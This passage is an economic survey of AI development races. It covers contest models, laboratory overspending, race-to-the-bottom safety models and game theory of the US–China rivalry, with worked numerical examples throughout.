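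This is the basis of the exclusion principle, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) applied in *Rigging the lobbying process* to politicians who collect contributions from lobbyists. A politician who wants as much money as possible may do best to exclude the lobbyists who want the favour most, because the others will then contribute more. Gale and Stegeman object that this works only if the politician has to reward the highest bidder. They argue that a politician who could require the strongest lobbyist to outbid the others by a wide margin would collect more by letting it compete.

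*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that the exclusion principle, under which removing the strongest bidder can raise total spending, fails in Tullock contests, the lottery model. Whether a strong entrant escalates a contest for AGI could therefore depend on how much luck affects the outcome. If progress depended almost entirely on who had the most chips, the contest would resemble an auction, and a state with an overwhelming budget might cause its rivals to give up. If a smaller developer could win through one good idea, the contest would be more like a lottery. Nobody knows which model is closer. The lottery is probably the better starting point because research involves a lot of luck, but huge training runs make the contest more like an auction.

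Poorer contestants don't always back down, however. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argues that they often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Unlike in Tullock's model, each side divides its resources between producing things and fighting over what both produce.

Suppose a rich side has 200 units of resources and a poor side has 100, and each gets a share of their joint output equal to its share of the total resources put into fighting. In equilibrium, each puts 75 into fighting, which is three-quarters of the poor side's resources but only three-eighths of the rich side's. They split the remaining 150 equally, so the poor side gets half of the output despite starting with a third of the resources. The poor side commits a larger share of its resources to fighting because production would not have earned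 it much, and because some of what it fights over is the rich side's output. North Korea's nuclear programme fits this pattern reasonably well.

Hirshleifer makes an exception for conflict that is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in fighting brings a large advantage in the outcome. In that case, the richer side gains relatively. It may also matter who the rivals are. In the model in *The paradox of power revisited*, the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups, because more productive groups can more easily mobilise resources against outsiders. On that account, a poor but determined faction could do well in a struggle within one country, while a poor country would have a harder time against a rich one.

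### Leaders, followers and leapfrogging

In all these models everyone chooses a budget once, but real research takes years, and companies can react to each other along the way. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the study of such reactions to work by Fudenberg and others in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987.

Fudenberg and his co-authors asked when a patent race stays competitive and when it turns into a monopoly. If two companies can see each other's progress perfectly, even a tiny head start is enough to end the race. Suppose one company is a month ahead. If the follower speeds up, the leader will notice and speed up too, and will still finish first. The follower expects to lose whatever it spends, so it gives up immediately, and the leader can then slow down.

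The result changes if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake the leader without first drawing level. A lucky discovery or a delay before the leader finds out what the follower has been doing could make this possible. The follower then has a chance of winning, so the leader has to keep working.

Harris and Vickers studied races in which chance affects every step. They found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and that both work harder when the gap between them is small. Laboratory races give some support to both findings. Sheremeta reports that effort falls as one contestant gets further ahead, and that people who have made more progress tend to try harder.

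The gaps between AI developers are currently short, and developers hide their best models from each other. Both features keep followers in a race, and the leader can't be sure that no one is about to overtake it. If a leader did pull far ahead and everyone could see it, these models of races would predict less spending, even if AGI had become more valuable.

### What people do in laboratory contests

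Economists have tested Tullock's model many times with real money. In the first such experiment, in 1989, Millner and Pratt paired people to compete for $8. By Tullock's formula each person should have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

Almost every later experiment has also found overspending. Sheremeta reviewed 30 studies with equal contestants, and people overspent significantly in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%. Across those 28 studies it ranged from 10% to 256%, and in some of them the average participant lost money. The excess also grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment it was 30% with two people, 61% with four and 230% with nine, which implies that the groups of nine spent nearly three times the prize's value.

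Part of the explanation is that people make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the formula has each of them spending 22.5. Those with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. The size of the budget doesn't affect the formula's result here, but someone who is confused and picks a number more or less at random will, on average, pick a higher one if the budget allows it.

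People also spend because they like winning. After 30 rounds of another experiment, Sheremeta offered participants the chance to compete for a prize of zero and told them clearly that they would not get back anything they spent. More than 40% spent money anyway, and they tended to be those who had spent more when the prize was real. Competition between countries is worrying because groups overspend even more than individuals do. One possible reason is that loyalty to one's own side adds to the pleasure of beating another.

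Company boards may not behave like people in a laboratory, who play for a few dollars and suffer little if they lose. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) tested one such difference in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* by making failure matter. Four people repeatedly competed for shares of a prize of 100. The formula gives spending of 18.75 each, while someone who cares only about outlasting the others should spend 25. The experimenters occasionally replaced one player, choosing whoever had done worst in the last round in one version and somebody at random in the other. People spent less when poor performance could get them removed, although theory predicted they would spend more. Their average spending was close to 25, while the people who faced random removal behaved erratically and often spent well above that.

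This suggests that companies at risk of bankruptcy may be more disciplined than experimental subjects usually are. But total spending was still high, since four people who spend 25 each together spend the full value of the prize. A developer whose backers will cover its losses for years may also feel little of this pressure.

Experience also reduces overspending. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in their own *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies and found that people overspend more in one-off contests than in repeated ones. AI companies get practice each time they release a model, but a contest over a decisive strategic advantage might happen only once.

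In experiments, the theory predicts whether effort rises or falls much better than it predicts the amount of effort. According to Sheremeta, total effort rises with the prize and with the number of contestants, even though effort per person may fall as more people join. If the same is true of AI, a larger prize should lead to more spending, and the formulas may well underestimate how much.

### Do bigger markets draw more research?

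Outside the laboratory, economists can rarely observe effort directly. They see results, which also depend on ability and luck. The best-known evidence on how the size of a reward affects research comes from medicine.

*Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, used the changing age of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded for reasons unrelated to scientific advances. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market brought roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), by Pierre Dubois and colleagues, used newer data and methods and found a far smaller increase of about 0.23%. At that rate, a market ten times as large would bring only about 1.7 times as many new drugs.

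Both studies found that larger markets led to more new drugs, but their estimates of the effect differ enormously. Neither directly tests the Tullock contest. They counted new drugs rather than research spending. Several companies can also sell different drugs for the same illness, so a growing market can attract more research without anyone competing harder for a single prize. The studies give good reason to believe that larger rewards attract more research, but they can't show that rivals' spending on AGI will rise in proportion to its value.

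### When a larger prize doesn't raise spending

The simplest reason spending stops rising with the prize is that contestants run out of money. Suppose neither company in the original example can raise more than 100. As the prize grows from 100 to 400, each increases its spending from 25 to 100, then can't go higher. At a prize of 1,000, each would like to spend 250. If only one company is limited to 100, its richer rival spends 216 instead of 250, because that gives it the best return against an opponent spending 100. The two experiments in Sheremeta's review that found no significant overspending both had tight spending limits. In one, people could spend no more than 20 on a prize worth 72.

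Che and Gale found in 1998 that capping bids in an all-pay auction with two bidders may raise their total spending, because the stronger bidder can no longer scare off the weaker one. Fang showed that this doesn't happen in a Tullock contest. A shortage of equipment differs from a shortage of money, because companies competing for a fixed supply of chips may pay far more for them without doing more research.

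Some actors also have limited aims. A state that wants only to be safe from domination, for example, gains nothing extra when AGI becomes more profitable. Suppose the prize rises from 100 to 400 for one contestant but stays at 100 for the other. The first raises its spending from 25 to 64, and the second cuts back to 16. Together they spend 80, whereas they would have spent 200 if the prize had risen to 400 for both. There is a hint of a similar effect in Chowdhury and Marini's data. Overspending rises with people's budgets until they have about 1.4 times the value of the prize, and then it falls. Chowdhury and Marini interpret this as a sign that people who feel rich care less about winning.

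A contestant whose rivals spend heavily may not respond to a larger prize either. If two states together spend 200, a company whose prize grows from 100 to 190 would still do best to spend nothing.

Contestants may not notice that the prize has grown. Suppose it rises from 100 to 1,000, but one company still believes it is 100 and keeps spending 25. The better-informed company then needs to spend only about 133 to get the best return, for a total of about 158. If the other company later realises what is at stake, each will spend 250, and their combined spending will more than triple to 500 without any change in AI itself.

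## Does tougher competition make developers take larger risks?

A company that cuts corners on a dangerous technology gets the benefit of moving faster, while everyone shares the danger. In most models of the AI race, tougher competition therefore makes developers less careful. These models give fairly good reasons to expect developers to take more risk when there are more rivals or a larger prize. They are much less reliable for estimating how much more risk developers would take, or whether fear of a catastrophe would make any of them more cautious.

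Suppose three companies will each be worth $100 billion if AI goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. One of them can skip a month of safety tests, which would win it $2 billion of its rivals' business but add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. It gains $2 billion and loses an expected $1 billion, so it skips the tests, even though the extra risk costs the three companies an expected $3 billion in total. If its rivals do the same, no company gains any business, and each is an expected $3 billion worse off. These figures don't include the expected harm to people outside the companies, who also bear the risk.

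### The first model of a race to cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

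Teams also differ in enmity, or how much they mind losing to a rival that builds AI safely. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they find losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its only rival by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by going just below 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the follower will do that, because it prefers even a 30% chance of surviving to enjoy victory to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where the follower can't overtake it even by taking no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.6, with a 40% risk of disaster, because the follower does no better by winning recklessly than by letting the more careful leader win. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided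 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Adding more teams raises the risk because the two most capable are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk is lower when teams differ more in capability, since a team with a big lead can be careful without losing the race.

*Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, the risk in the same example is 50% rather than 67%. Once they know both, the team that is behind can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and a leader with a small lead has to respond.

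This result depends heavily on what the teams learn and when. In the model, each team chooses once and can't react to the others afterwards. By contrast, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that rivals who can see when the others stop will all stop by a certain point, but slow or unreliable monitoring can let them race on until disaster. Seeing that a rival has stopped is therefore reassuring, although knowing that it is close behind may be dangerous.

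### Racing for something that isn't worth having

No team in the early model can end up with less than zero, so none has reason to regret entering. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies may race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and as the industry splits into more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. Reaching AGI is worth it on average only below a critical market size, but companies keep racing above that size.

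Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every company 200. With two companies in the race, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so the winner expects to gain 40. With five companies, the risk is 40%, and the winner expects to lose 20. But a company that drops out expects to lose 80 if the others carry on at the same risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that companies suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

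This may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions, without assuming that they are insincere. A rule that slowed everyone would relieve them of competitive pressure they can't escape alone.

The critical size also affects whether giving companies more resources makes them safer. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, they also make AGI less likely to end in disaster when it arrives, because companies can invest in both speed and safety. In an industry above that size, more resources make disaster more likely. A government that rationed chips among a handful of developers might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

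Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect rivals' decisions at all. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability p it is safe, and the first to deploy gets a prize V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss of D. The first therefore expects

pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the second expects −(1 − p)D. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I.

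If p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200, each rival would rather deploy first than second once the prize exceeds 12.5. But the first to deploy can expect a profit only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a prize of 50, for example, the first to deploy expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 40. If D doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 112.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any of them.

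With these numbers, rivals enter the region as the prize grows and eventually leave it as the prize grows further, but they can still be worse off overall. At a prize of 100, the first to deploy expects to gain 30 and the second expects to lose 40, for a combined expected loss of 10.

However, if neither rival deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 10 or 40. Tan leaves out this possibility by assuming that the race is already under way and the other side will go ahead. The Abraham study looks at the choice before a race begins and finds that fear of AGI's costs can make mutual restraint stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also lets players choose a moratorium and argues that self-interest could lead countries to one.

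The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose that when one rival holds back, the other feels less rushed and makes its AGI 90% safe instead of 80%. With a prize of 50 and a D of 200, a rival loses 10 by going first and 20 by going second, so it still prefers to go first. If D is 400, it loses 50 by going first and 40 by going second, so the worse catastrophe now deters it from going first. Tan assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time but compares the two payoffs at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out any safety gained from research while a rival waits.

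A larger potential catastrophe can also give a developer more reason to go first, if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes that its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, a D of 200 adds 20 to the value of going first. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. They can't all be right that they are the most careful, but fear of disaster could make each of them hurry.

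A penalty only on the company that deploys unsafe AGI would not cancel out. In Tan's model, a penalty of twice D makes two rivals wait until deployment benefits them jointly. No company could put up enough money to cover global ruin, but smaller penalties would still help.

### How much slower would developers go if they moved together?

Gan models how racing affects the risk of catastrophe during takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more powerful. In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months and brings a 75% probability of catastrophe when the companies race. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, takeoff lasts 69 months and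 the probability is 6%.

Delay helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger, which Gan measures in a unit close to percentage points of risk when the risk is small. For a racing company, the minimum is

Nr + k(N − 1)s.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. k is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds in the contest, and s is the winner's prize as a share of what the industry will be worth. Gan sets r at 0.25%, s at one half and k at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

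Under the common rule, a month of delay has to remove 0.25 points of danger to make up for the delayed profits. A racing company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points. The company will therefore refuse to wait a month unless doing so removes about 8.3 points of danger, 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

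| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving first earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
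| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

It's hard to say how much of the extra risk comes from the prize for speed and how much from companies ignoring the danger to others. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only another 39% of the original gap. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. Either cause alone would produce much less extra risk than both together, because each makes the other worse.

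A larger prize increases the danger. If the prize makes up three-quarters of the industry's value instead of half, companies put everything they can into capability research and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%. If it makes up only a quarter, the share going to capability research falls to 8% and the probability of catastrophe drops to 49%.

The effect of more rivals depends partly on the table's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors bring more danger, using quite different rules, so this is one of the better-supported results.

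In the model, open source would slow companies to the same pace as a common rule would, if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the others, so each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Such partial openness could leave much of the race intact.

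One company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, rivals slow down when a company can convincingly commit to safety. But in Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a little restraint if the prize is small compared with what companies will be worth anyway.

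These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chooses k to make that their best choice. Gan therefore sets the speed of the race in advance and uses the model to estimate how much slower companies would go if their incentives changed.

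The figure of 69 months is also hard to take literally. The common rule leaves almost no computing power for capability research, yet the model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months throughout, growing nearly 3,000-fold. Investors might not pay for that growth if new models stopped appearing. The companies' payoffs leave out income from customers during takeoff. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, it would reduce the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

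If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap on average. If that full-speed probability is below about 12%, companies would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if there were no prize for arriving first. According to Gan, AI researchers' median risk estimates in surveys are 5% to 10%, although the surveys weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. Developers who believe such figures may hurry mainly because they see little to gain from waiting.

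### What people do when they can cut corners

Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a race between two companies. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps and brings a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever is in front when it ends wins 100 points, and tied players share them. Winners then risk losing everything they have earned. The risk is 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally less for one who chose it less often.

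At the 90% setting, two players who always choose Safe can each expect about 59 points in a race of average length, compared with about 7 for two who always choose Unsafe. But a player who expects the other to stay Safe has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once, because a single Unsafe round out of nine would win the race and bring an expected 99 points.

The planned comparison showed no clear difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% risk settings. This is surprising because a simulation in which successful strategies spread predicts 98% Unsafe choices at the lower risk and 2% at the higher one. In exploratory analyses, Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind, but this evidence is only suggestive.

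Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared 340 of the human players with 60 players' records from each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. In races among three to five language models, Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players.

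That last finding is weak evidence against the theory, because some language models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small Qwen model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but predicted the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Merely relabelling the options could also change its choices.

The game also leaves out the danger that one developer's risk-taking poses to others. Only a winner can suffer the setback, and a reckless loser keeps its earnings. In an earlier model of the AI race, *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger also falls only on the developer taking the risk. These games can show whether people take risks when they fall behind, but not whether they care less about danger when others bear most of it.

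Real scientific races provide better evidence that a larger prize leads to hastier work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who compete to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional structure. A public database records how long each project took and objective measures of the structure's quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to estimate how important its structure would be. Proteins with higher estimated importance attracted more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced worse structures.

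Hill and Stein tested whether more important proteins were just harder to study by looking at scientists in large research consortia, whose careers depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality structures was weaker for these scientists, which suggests that fear of losing the race was partly to blame. A poor protein structure is much less dangerous than a badly tested AI, and another team can improve the structure later. But biologists cut corners when competing only for credit and career advancement, and AI developers are competing for far more.

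### Do speed and safety have to conflict?

The main models of risk-taking assume that developers must divide the same resources between speed and safety. But safety work sometimes also improves the product. For example, safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. A developer that does this kind of work to attract customers will do more of it when competition gets tougher.

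Behaviour at AI companies fits both views. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable AI, as a sign that developers trade safety for speed. But the team's two leaders had just resigned, and a company can reorganise its research for many reasons. OpenAI's later decision to delay Astra for extra safety tests is evidence against Tan's view.

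Customers can reward safety only if they notice it. They can see when a chatbot invents facts or leaks their data, but they can't judge whether a company has reduced a small risk of global catastrophe, and most of the benefit would go to people who bought from someone else. Airlines became more competitive after the United States stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978, and their accident rate kept falling. But a crash mostly hurts the business of the airline responsible, and the government still enforced safety standards. AI developers have a similar incentive to avoid embarrassing failures, but a much weaker one to avoid a disaster that would ruin their competitors too.

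Better safety research can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, if all three companies raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe is still 54% when they race, compared with 4% when they devote the same share under a common rule. The companies feel safer, so they put more into capability research. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels out 26% to 34% of the benefit. In this model, an agreement that covers safety checks but not speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, would lower the risk without slowing the race.

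*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a company to delay entering a market so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. The advantage of being first can still cause a race to deploy too early, and this is more likely when the companies' technologies are more alike. The leading AI developers train broadly similar systems in similar ways, so premature launches are a greater worry than delays.

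## Is the race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but it can't order a rival government to do the same. Many people conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma over AGI, in which each hurries even though both would prefer mutual restraint. They are right if a country gains more from hurrying than it loses from the extra danger. If it loses more, the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. Nobody can measure the gain or the danger, so which game they play depends largely on what their governments believe about both.

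### A prisoner's dilemma in numbers

In the RAND model from Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between baseline and accelerated development. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, because hasty development exposes both to the risk of uncontrolled AGI, misuse or war.

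Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries have equal chances of coming first unless only one holds back, in which case its chance falls to 25%. If either accelerates, AGI is built hastily and each country loses 10. If both hold back, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 70 (75% of 100, plus 25% of 20, minus 10), and the other expects 30. If both accelerate, each expects 50. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and each expects 50 instead of 60.

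In general, accelerating gains a country

(0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is the improvement in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize. In the example, that gain is 20. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever it exceeds c.

A larger prize makes the dilemma harder to escape. If coming first is worth 200, the gain from hurrying rises to 45, and c would have to be more than four times as large to remove the temptation. Since the prize also grows when losing gets worse, a country that only fears being dominated can be as tempted to hurry as one that hopes to dominate.

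If the prize returns to its original size and c rises to 30, the race becomes a trust dilemma. A country that accelerates alone expects 50, which is less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating too.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
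| First place worth 100, haste costs 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| First place worth 200, haste costs 10 | 110 | 145 | 55 | 100 | Prisoner's dilemma with more temptation |
| First place worth 100, haste costs 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Trust dilemma |
| The same, but each hasty country adds 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | Restraint is best either way |

The last row changes one of the model's assumptions. In the original version, a single hasty country does all the damage, so a second adds no danger by being hasty too. However large c is, restraint is therefore never a country's best choice when its rival is hasty. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty countries might be more dangerous than one. If each adds enough danger of its own, a country does better by holding back even when its rival doesn't.

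In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is greater than the gain from haste divided by c. If the gain is 20 and c is 30, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. If c is 1,000, it needs to be only a little more than 2% sure.

In this model, higher stakes push states towards racing only when the prize grows faster than the shared loss. If both grow tenfold, their ratio doesn't change, and states need exactly as much trust as before to avoid racing.

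### Arguments that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who favor racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any army. But a rival that believed this might go to war to stop the project. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and the few Americans who controlled it could overthrow their own government. Progress would also have to be extremely fast for one country to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

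In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If one country races alone, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. But the argument works only against people who expect superintelligence to be that powerful. If AGI brings a large but ordinary advantage and little danger, the countries could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

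Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that AI is an arms race, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for someone selfish. But Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could fear human extinction and still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10%.

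*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, works out how likely a catastrophe has to be before mutual restraint becomes stable. Suppose winning is worth W, catastrophe costs D, and a world without superintelligence counts as zero. A country that builds alone then expects to lose if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence would fail unless the probability was well above 50%. That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

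Passing the threshold isn't enough, however, because a country also needs some confidence that its rival is holding back. At exactly 10%, it would have to be certain, and at 20%, it would still need to be 44% sure. The ratio of D to W also depends on who is deciding. As a commenter on the essay notes, a leader might hope that superintelligence would let them live more or less forever, and so value winning far more than the country does.

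*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Edward Roussel et al.) presents a model in which pausing can be best for a country even if its rival races. Each of two countries either pauses, which makes any superintelligence it builds completely safe, or races, which creates a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a country that pauses can prevent one by winning anyway.

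In a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about how to succeed, the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* imply that two equally capable countries will both race if they think catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

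But in this model, a country that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence, so what Roussel and his co-authors call a moratorium is closer to slow and careful development. A real moratorium would also delay the benefits, which would probably make racing more tempting. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely. Their affiliation is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

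### What changes when countries choose repeatedly

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and a country that cheats may face retaliation. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. For simplicity, we ignore any income from AI before AGI arrives.

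In the first example, haste gains a country 20 and loses it 10. A country that cheats gets the 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, but it always loses the 10, because both countries accelerate from then on. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives within one round is above 50%, so restraint can be stable even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If first place is worth 200, cheating is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 22%.

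A round in this model is the time it takes to notice that a rival has accelerated. Restraint should therefore become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and easier if countries can check on each other quickly. Income earned before AGI also makes restraint easier if countries earn more when both are careful than when both rush. However, if the countries know which round will be the last, both accelerate in that round because neither fears retaliation. They then have nothing to lose by accelerating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

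Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth from cooperating, but a single round ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, each of which makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only once the game includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to more actors.

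The two studies model different choices. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can't attack each other, and a lead gained in one round doesn't carry over to the next. If early gains did carry over, retaliation might come too late to matter. A country that could strike first might also do so rather than wait to see whether its rival keeps its word. Repetition probably helps countries cooperate only if neither side can win or disable the other before the next round.

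### The case for getting ahead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for racing. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see how much they stood to gain from having it first. In terms of the RAND model, A would rise along with c. He also argued that a country could easily break out of a treaty, and that a lead of a few months might be enough to win permanently. He therefore wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, so that it could later take time to work on safety.

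Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, so it objects to the word "race", which implies a finish line. It mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression, cyberattacks and war. It also argues that a close contest would press companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a large lead would improve the prospects for talks with China about safety. It mostly proposes ways to hold China back, such as stopping chip smuggling and distillation.

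The claim about safety has some theoretical support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a bigger lead can be more careful. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that weaken its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used to put more weight on the dangers of rivalry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that he warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

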